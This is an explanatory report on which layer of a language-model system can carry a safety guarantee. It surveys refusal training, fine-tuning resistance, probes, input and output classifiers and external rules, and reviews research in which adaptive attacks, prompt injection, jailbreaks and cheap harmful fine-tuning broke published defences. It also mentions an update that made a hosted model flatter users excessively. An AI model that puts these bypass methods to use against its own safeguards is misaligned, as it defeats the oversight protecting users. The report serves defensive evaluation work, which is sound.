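# Which Layer of a Model Should Carry a Safety Guarantee

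## The five layers and what an attacker can reach

Companies train large language models on very large collections of writing, which include material that could help someone do harm, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens or the methods of fraud. A developer who wants a model to withhold that help can put a safeguard in any of five layers: the model's stored numbers (its weights), the way those weights respond to further training, the calculations the model performs as it runs, a check on the text going in and coming out, or the ordinary software around the model. These safeguards fail in different ways, largely because an attacker can reach some layers and not others.

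### From a request to an answer

Suppose a user asks for a convincing phishing email. The program splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In LFM2-8B-A1B, a small model whose dimensions appear in *SLEM* (2026), a paper on merging the parts of such models, each list has 2,048 numbers. The lists then pass through 24 network layers, the neural network's successive processing steps. Each network layer multiplies and adds the numbers in a set pattern, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes a new list for each token to the next.

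The multipliers are the *weights*. LFM2-8B-A1B has 8.3 billion of them, and they stay the same from one request to the next. The *activations* are the lists of numbers that pass between network layers, and they are new for every request. A 20-token request produces about a million of these numbers (20 × 24 × 2,048), even counting only each network layer's output.

After the last network layer, the program converts the final list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next. An answer begins with an apology and a refusal when the weights make those tokens probable after the request, and no step in the calculation checks the request against a list of forbidden topics.

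LFM2-8B-A1B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights for each token. Most of its network layers contain 32 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing calculation selects four of them for each token, so about 1.5 billion of the 8.3 billion weights are active at a time. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this design as the main way that commercial systems grow without a matching rise in running costs. The design also works in much larger models. The French company Mistral put the weights of its Large 4 model online in October 2026, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 52 billion of its trillion parameters (another name for weights) are active at a time.

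### Gradients and fine-tuning

Training sets the weights by repeated small corrections. The developer supplies example text, and the program computes the *loss*, a single number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, so moving every weight the opposite way lowers the loss. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, write the standard update as

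θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. If the entry for one weight is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.005. Every other weight moves at the same moment by its own amount.

*Fine-tuning* is this same procedure applied to a finished model with a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse, with examples that pair harmful requests with polite refusals. An attacker can run the same computation on examples that pair harmful requests with compliant answers, which is called *harmful fine-tuning*. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) formally defines the attacker's problem as finding weights that minimise the loss on a harmful dataset within a limited number of training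 steps. The analysis excludes attackers who have the resources to train a comparable model from scratch, which is reasonable because they don't need someone else's model.

### Five places for a safeguard

A safeguard in the **weights** is built into the released parameters, so the model does not give the harmful answer when someone runs it exactly as it shipped. Refusal training, unlearning and pretraining data filtering all aim at this. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge a model already has, and pretraining data filtering removes dangerous text before the model can learn from it.

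A safeguard in the **gradients** is meant to make harmful fine-tuning slow or expensive by shaping how the weights would change under further training. Two models can give the same answer to every prompt and still differ in how they would respond to that training.

A safeguard in the **activations** reads or changes those numbers while the model runs. A probe is a small classifier that reads them, while steering alters them to change the model's behaviour. Both need extra code that runs alongside the model on each request.

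At the layer of **inputs and outputs**, a separate classifier reads the request, the answer, or both, and estimates whether the text is harmful. Llama Guard and WildGuard are well-known examples. These classifiers learn from labelled text, so they will be wrong about some texts, and nobody can list those texts in advance.

**Rules outside the model** are ordinary program logic in which a programmer has specified a condition and a consequence. For example, if an assistant may send email only to addresses in the company directory, the program checks the recipient against the directory and blocks the message if there is no match, whatever the model has written. A cap on requests per account and an identity check at sign-up are also rules. A rule does what its code specifies, so it fails when the code has a fault or when the rule allows something harmful.

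*SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt-based attacks and defences, uses a different classification. It groups rule-based filters with other output filters because they all act on the model's response. That grouping is sensible for a system diagram, but the split between learned and written checks is more useful for judging a safety claim. A keyword blocklist operates on text, but it is still a written rule, so anyone with the code can work out exactly what it will block and see that a paraphrase will get through.

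Some safeguards are hard to assign to a layer. *GAVEL* (2026) applies written rules to a model's activations, following the cybersecurity practice of sharing detection rules. The rules use ordinary logic, but they depend on readings of the activations and can be no more reliable than those readings, so this safeguard belongs with the activations.

### What counts as a guarantee

A *safety guarantee* is a stated limit on what a stated class of attacker can obtain, with a reason the limit holds for the whole class. *Measured resistance* is the finding that a safeguard withstood particular attacks up to a particular budget. Unlike measured resistance, a guarantee also covers untried attacks that fall within its class.

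The difference between a guarantee and a measurement is separate from the difference between strong and weak resistance. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines resistance as strong if the model never crosses the defender's threshold of harmfulness, however long training runs, and weak if crossing it takes at least some number of steps. These terms differ only in the attacker's budget, so either kind of resistance could be proved or just measured. A proof that every attack in some class needs a million steps would guarantee weak resistance. A hundred failed attacks with enormous budgets would be a measurement that suggests strong resistance, but it wouldn't prove that the next attack would fail. The paper recommends that researchers look for bounds on the number of samples needed to undo a defence, which would be a valuable guarantee of weak resistance.

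Such proofs are scarce. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, report that no existing method for resisting further training comes with a theoretical guarantee. They prove that their own method slows training when no adversary is at work, but also that an attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore fast training with only a linear increase in model size. Whether the slowdown holds depends on the class of attacker, so a claim that doesn't specify the class is hard to interpret.

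A theorem can also bound a quantity in the wrong direction. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an earlier argument for why harmful fine-tuning would be slow relied on an upper bound on the distance between the current weights and the attacker's goal. The defender needs a lower bound, because an upper bound still allows that distance to be small.

Measured resistance can still be useful if developers claim no more than they tested. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ask developers either to test against the whole range of changes an attacker could make to the weights or to describe a narrower threat and claim resistance only to that. Their example of a narrower claim is the burglary rating for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools.

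The TL-15 test covers only the door and front face of a safe, according to both a guide from the US Naval Facilities Engineering Service Center and ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005). The Navy guide lists the tools as hand tools, picking tools, portable power tools, grinding points, drills up to half an inch and devices that apply pressure. The TL-30 rating adds power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, and cutting torches fall under another rating. According to American Security's *UL Rated Safes*, a manufacturer's account of the procedure, two testers study the engineering drawings beforehand and get around 20 minutes to plan. The clock runs only while a tool is on the safe, and the safe fails if they defeat the lock or make an opening of six square inches. The manufacturer also describes a five-minute test of the body, which neither the Navy guide nor the scope of the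 standard includes under TL-15.

None of this rules out an expert opening the door in 14 minutes, so TL-15 is measured resistance. But a buyer knows who attacked, with what, where, for how long, and what would have counted as a break. The testers also knew the design, so theirs was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence.

Comparing a model's safeguards to a safe makes them look stronger than they are. A burglar has to open each safe separately, but someone who strips the safeguards from a model can post the result online for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) counts thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A fifteen-minute delay also helps the owner of a safe because a guard may arrive in that time, but nobody will interrupt an attacker who works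 on a downloaded copy at home.

### Three levels of access

Three levels of attacker access matter here. At the first, the attacker can only send queries. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) defines this attacker as one who has no access to weights, gradients or internal representations, but can write any prompt, read the response and try again. At the second, the attacker is a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service and uploads examples, while the company runs the training on its own machines and serves the resulting model. At the third, the attacker has downloaded or stolen the weights.

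| Layer | Sends queries | Uses hosted fine-tuning | Holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Cannot read or change them | Changes them through uploaded examples; cannot read them | Reads, changes or deletes any of them |
| Gradients | No access | Chooses examples that shape them; the provider runs the steps | Computes them with any data and any training method |
| Activations | Influences them only through wording | Also shifts them by changing the weights; cannot read them | Reads and overwrites them; deletes any probe or steering code |
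| Inputs and outputs | Writes inputs and reads outputs; cannot change the classifier | The same | Deletes the classifier |
| Rules outside the model | Cannot change them | The same | Deletes those on their own machine; rules on other people's systems remain |

The defender has few good options in the right-hand column. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone with the model, and add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They see the practical aim as making harmful fine-tuning onerous enough. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) acknowledges that classifiers such as Llama Guard remain useful in a deployed service, but they cannot prevent anyone from changing the weights. A developer can still hope to slow such an attacker at the weights and the gradients. A rule at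 another layer can work only if it guards something the attacker does not control, such as a company's database whose password does not come with a copy of the model.

Hosted fine-tuning falls between closed models and open weights. Customers of a fine-tuning service can change weights they never see, and Casper and colleagues note that several published tampering attacks used such services. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) therefore oversimplifies when it treats changes to weights as a threat only to open models, on the ground that users of closed models cannot access the weights. The provider of a hosted service can still inspect the uploaded examples, test the resulting model, and leave its classifiers and rules running. Nguyen and colleagues accordingly evaluate their defence in two settings: a hosted service, where harmful examples are hidden among harmless ones, and open weights, where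 the attacker trains only on harmful data and varies the training procedure.

A developer who releases weights cannot later move attackers back to a lower level of access. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. Models with downloadable weights are only about four months behind closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

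### Where a method acts and where its claim must hold

A training method can act on one layer and support a claim about another. The hard case is representation noising, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) designed in *Representation Noising* to push a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise before release. The weights store the change, but the claim is that future harmful fine-tuning should take more steps than the attacker's budget allows.

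This method could fit under any of three layers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) groups it with defences that eliminate harmful representations, which describes how the method works. To assess the safety claim, it helps to ask what an attacker would have to do to refute it. They would have to fine-tune the model, so the claim belongs to the gradient layer. Finding pure noise in the activations on the day of release would not settle the matter, because the open question is how fast training can rebuild what the noise replaced.

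The same method can also support claims at two layers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit breaking as training small additional sets of weights so that activations on harmful text point at right angles to their original direction. If the developer claims that the shipped model will not produce harmful answers, the claim is about the weights, and prompts alone could refute it. If the developer also claims that this effect survives fine-tuning, that second claim is about gradients, and prompts that fail to produce harmful answers don't support it, however many are tried. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a warning from Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning typically learns a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and that a little further training can revive them.

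A claim about gradients, even if true, covers only attacks that use gradients. Someone who holds the weights can also prune the model by deleting selected weights, and Qi and colleagues note that the threat model for representation noising does not include pruning.

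## How adaptive attackers test a safety claim

Attackers can plan their attack after a safeguard is built. They can read its published description, study the code if it is available, and try a few approaches before choosing one. Test results against attacks that predate the safeguard are therefore weak evidence of how well it will withstand people who set out to break it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires an adaptive attack to come after the developer has fixed every detail of the defence. If the developer then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as an adaptive test, and an attacker who knows the new version must test it again.

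The assumption that the attacker knows the design comes from cryptography, where it goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A real attacker may not know which safeguard a company runs, but the company can't count on keeping the design secret, and people can learn a lot about a hidden safeguard by watching which attempts fail.

The result also depends on how the tester combines the attacks. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. An attacker who can choose between them succeeds on every image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related argument about jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. The most successful version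 of a jailbreak fails on some requests where other versions succeed, so a developer who patches only against that version may leave the model vulnerable to the others on those requests.

### The record from image classifiers

Researchers learned most of this from image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it wrongly. Attackers usually find one with the same gradient calculation used to train the network, but they adjust the pixels instead of the weights, to increase the loss instead of reducing it.

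One early response was to detect the altered images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

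One of these defences gave a classifier of handwritten digits an extra label meaning "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the altered images from an attacker who was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the defended network, the attack succeeded every time. The defence only raised the average size of the alteration from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%.

Developers responded by testing more carefully. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences whose developers had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and bypassed all of them.

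Almost all of the thirteen teams had seriously tried to attack their own defence adaptively. Some reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others optimised a quantity that did not closely match the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have failed. One defence masked the gradients that attackers usually follow, which blocks gradient-based search but does not remove the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

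### What survived

One approach that held up was adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as an optimisation problem. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small after an attacker has done their worst:

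min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is an alteration from an allowed set S, and E is the average over the training data. At each step the program searches for the alteration that most increases the current network's error, then updates the weights to reduce that error. The attack changes whenever the weights do, so the network can't succeed by memorising a fixed collection of altered images.

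Mądry and colleagues describe the result as a security guarantee against a "first-order adversary", meaning one who relies on gradients. By this report's definitions it is measured resistance, because there is no proof that the search inside the training loop finds the worst alteration. It also covers only alterations in the set S, so training a network against tiny changes to pixel values doesn't ensure that it will handle rotated images correctly.

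Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, supply a proof for a different method. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a vote. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has probability pA among the noisy copies and the runner-up has probability pB, then no alteration smaller than R can change the result of the vote, where

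R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Since 90% of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who stays inside that radius could change one value by just under 0.64, or a thousand values by 0.02 each, without changing the vote.

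The proof works because altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and after a short shift the new cloud still mostly overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a shift of size d lowers the winning label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts a position on the curve back into a probability. In the example, a shift of 0.32 leaves the winning label with at least 74% of the vote. The guarantee stops at a shift of 0.64, which could lower that share to exactly 50%.

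The theorem gives a full safety guarantee. It assumes nothing about how the classifier works or how the attacker searches, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is the largest possible given only pA and pB, because for any larger shift, some classifier with the same values would change its answer. In practice the program must estimate the probabilities by sampling, which leaves a small chance of error that the tester can set in advance.

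The guarantee reduces accuracy, though. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was provably correct on 49% of test images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, those figures fell to 12% and 44%.

The guarantee is also hard to carry over to language. The theorem holds only if the attacker stays within a set distance of the original image, but someone who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot doesn't have to stay near any original wording. They can rewrite the request, translate it or spread it over several messages without changing what they are asking for. Yet adding the word "not" is a small edit that reverses a sentence's meaning. A developer might prove that a text classifier's verdict survives any change of up to three words. That would be a real guarantee, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who changes thirty. The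 method also relies on a vote over labels, and a chatbot produces pages of free text instead of a label.

### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025, developers of defences for language models typically tested them with a fixed list of old attacks, or with a generic attack algorithm on a small budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) judges this testing to be worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve published defences with attackers who adapted to each one.

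Some of the twelve defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks. The others are meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts for them instead of its user. Prompt injection matters most for agents, models that can use tools such as an email account. Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office tasks for agents.

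The researchers drew on four families of attack and chose whichever seemed most likely to work against each defence:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose replacement tokens. They remain unreliable on text, and the team used one against a single defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding its better attempts. Each target got 32 sessions of five attempts.
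- Search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, up to a limit of 800 queries.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the defences are trained into the model's weights, and adaptive attacks broke all three. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own activations on harmful text, failed on every request in a standard set of harmful requests. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, failed in every case tested. Against Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier results on image models, where training against a fixed or weak set of attacks did not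 generalise either.

The other nine defences work at the input and output layer. Three add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. RPO adds an optimised passage to discourage harmful answers. Reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time, and the gradient attack beat it 96% of the time.

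Four more are detectors, small classifiers that look for malicious text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model behind them, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor let through 90% or more of the attacks. PIGuard let through 71%, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

The remaining two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret phrase to repeat and treats the incoming text as suspicious if the model fails to repeat it. The attackers bypassed it in every case and made the system do their task with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a dummy task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions anyway. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of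 this design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

The fixed attacks could be misleading in a way that had nothing to do with the defences. These are the success rates that Nasr and colleagues measured on AgentDojo for two of the underlying models:

| Defence added | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
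|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested on that model would have received a perfect score. The choice of model also mattered more than most of the defences, since GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted the search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with any defence except PIGuard.

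People were still the best attackers in 2025. People and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them made independent attempts while the program had one run per scenario. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two.

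Most individual human attempts failed, however. With MELON protecting a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, down from 11.1% without it. An attacker with unlimited attempts needs only one success, so a guarantee should be judged by the collective success rate of 100%. A service that can detect and block repeated attempts has more reason to care about the 0.4%.

The audit has other limits. Its scores can't be compared across defences, because the team used each defence's original test, and those tests differ in their tasks and in what counts as success. The attackers had ample computing power, and the team did not try to find the least needed to break each defence, which a buyer would need to know for something like a burglary rating. Against the detectors, the search program also had access to the detector's confidence score, which a company doesn't have to reveal.

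The audit also did not cover every layer. It tested no defence against harmful fine-tuning, no probe, and no system like CaMeL that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues explain that their attacks were bound to fail against such systems in most of the chosen scenarios, because the hidden instructions arrive too late to change the plan. They add that these systems suit only some tasks. The audit therefore provides strong evidence about prompts, detectors and training on prepared attacks, but almost none about rules outside the model.

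A stronger attack doesn't correct every fault in a test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a case in which the attack, prompts, defence and judge stayed the same, but the defence had a significant benefit in either three of four settings or none, depending only on which text the tester let it read.

### Replies and later tests

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, accept that tests with fixed attacks overstate robustness, but object that people helped to generate many of the attacks in the twelve-defence audit, so others can't easily repeat it or scale it up. They overstate the audit attacker's access when they describe it as having the weights, since the audit used gradients only against RPO. They deliberately limit their own automated attacker, which doesn't know which defence is running and learns only whether an attempt succeeded. It still raised the success rate against PIGuard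 from zero to 28% on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports a smaller gap. On a small Qwen model, the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% with the best fixed attack to 41.8% with the best adaptive one. Attack success rates reached up to 50% against PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, which had looked strongest. The models and attackers differ from those in the 2025 audit, so these lower rates don't refute it. They suggest that "above 90%" describes a determined attacker and shouldn't be used to predict how every attacker will perform.

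A later version of *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applies the method to newer models. It reports that the training cut attack success on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2% for one recent Qwen model. The AgentDojo attacks are again fixed, although the paper also tests a standard gradient attack.

A standard gradient attack may not be enough to test a safety claim. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented new gradient attacks by testing and recombining more than 30 existing ones. The best new attack forced the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign to output a chosen word 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method, even though the agents had developed it on unrelated models. The attack requires the model's weights, so the result is little evidence of what someone who can only send queries could do.

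The 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is now weaker, but automation was still patchy in early 2026. On *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents try to break published image defences without help, the best scores that *Claudini* cites are 21% on real research code and 75% on simplified exercises.

An attack's success depends as much on the target model as on the method. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that a search-based attack succeeded 45.2% of the time on a small open model, compared with 24.1% for a standard gradient attack. On GPT-5, the search-based attack succeeded in only about 5% of attempts, though it succeeded at least once in four tries on about 30% of tasks. Attacks built on the small models did not transfer to GPT-5, so a failed transfer attack is poor evidence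 that a model is robust.

Tests of checks outside the model have so far gone better for the defender. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets through nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only one held, a check that ordinary application code ran on each response, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A program can search for a secret because it is a specific piece of text, but harmful advice has no such fixed form.

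In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn that nobody has put this class of defence through anything like the twelve-defence audit. They ran a small test of Progent, which checks an agent's actions against written rules. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handmade adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Progent also held up in the tests by Ma and colleagues, so the results are encouraging, though the attackers were modest.

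*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to bring adversarial training to language models. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, and a varied group of defending models against each other, so the attacks kept changing as the defenders improved. This applies the idea of Mądry and colleagues, with a language model searching for the attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate training examples for GPT-5.6. On scenarios kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. On other attacks and tasks held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted about 50% to 89% of the time.

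The order in which attacker and defender adapt matters here too. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the test, GPT-Red could query the new model and revise its attempts, but it had not been trained against it. GPT-5.6 also withstood every attack in a collection written by people for a 2025 competition, but that collection was fixed by then. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that robustness is far from solved.

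A model's near-perfect score against one attacker may not hold against a stronger one. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks written by people now succeed less than 1% of the time on Google's recent Gemini models. They built an automated attacker from 16 cooperating agents and ran it on 100 scenarios, with external defences switched off. When weaker Gemini models drove the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted for 150 queries in all or almost all of the scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon drove the attack, it resisted for 150 queries in 87% of scenarios and for the full budget of 320 queries in 66%.

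The attackers in that test aimed for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so a model that can detect danger might do better against harmful ones. Still, the defending model stayed the same, and its score fell from nearly perfect to 66% because the attacker became more capable and had more tries.

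## Refusal trained into the weights

Refusal training changes a finished model's weights so that it will probably decline a harmful request. Qi and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on durable safeguards, describe it as the industry's main method for reducing misuse. It supports the narrow claim that a model with exactly these weights will usually refuse.

With hosted fine-tuning, every customer who uploads a dataset gets a model with new weights, and the original model's refusal rate is poor evidence of the new model's. Refusal training alone therefore can't support a promise that customers' models will refuse harmful requests. That promise depends on the whole service, including how the provider screens the data and tests the fine-tuned models.

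### How training produces a refusal

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which uses requests paired with the responses they want. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is a user's request, sᵢ is the developer's standing instructions, aᵢ is the desired response, and p is the probability the model gives that response. The first word of a refusal adds about 3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 5%, but only 0.05 if the probability is 95%. The formula isn't specific to safety, so it describes harmful fine-tuning equally well.

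Preference training usually comes next. People, or another model, compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta put the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model through five rounds of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on about 100,000 safety examples.

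Some developers have since changed the behaviour they train for. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be as helpful as possible within safety limits. It gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from a hobbyist or from someone building a bomb. A partial answer can suit such a question better than a flat refusal, but this behaviour is still trained into the weights.

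### What the weights store

Refusal training somewhat changes the values of a model's weights but not their number. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several studies of what those changes do. One study found that about 3% of the weights were critical to safety. In another, adding a single pattern to the activations of 13 chat models caused refusal, and removing it suppressed refusal, although later work disagrees about whether one pattern is enough. A study of DPO found that the training taught a model to bypass its ability to write toxic text but left that ability in place.

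This matches the "wrapper" account that Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) give in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small models to count letters, mostly the letter *a*, then fine-tuned them to count *b* on strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. A model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s as before and adding one. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the original ability, and a simple probe could still recover the number of *a*s from the activations.

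Their second experiment is closer to refusal. They trained models to write simple stories, fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They compared these models with a control whose original training had included no twists. Before retraining, two of the six fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same as the control. After 30 steps of retraining, the two models had reached 56% and 44%, against 31% for the control. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 81%, against 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The other four models are weaker evidence, because the fine-tuning had never properly stopped them from writing twists.

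These were small models with artificial tasks, and higher learning rates sometimes changed the original computation more deeply. Still, if refusal in chat models is a small change that leaves the underlying abilities intact, training on a few examples should remove it, even on topics those examples don't cover, and the model should stay about as capable as before.

### The breaks of 2023

Four papers from October and November 2023 provide a test. Two are by Qi and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. The other two are *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, and *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, by Zhan, Fang and colleagues.

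| Study | Model | Attacker's budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | 10 examples, under $0.20 | 1.8% harmful | 88.8% harmful |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B chat | 10 examples | 0.3% harmful | 50.0% harmful |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B chat | 100 examples | 0.3% harmful | 80.0% harmful |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open models | 100 examples, one GPU-hour | 0–25.5% violations | 98–99.5% violations |
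| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B chat | One GPU, under $200 | 95% refused | 0.6% refused |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 (hosted) | 340 examples, under $245 | 6.8% harmful | 94.9% harmful |

The rows use different questions and judges, so small differences between them mean little. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, so their results don't show that every answer was useful to a criminal. They kept their dataset private to make misuse harder.

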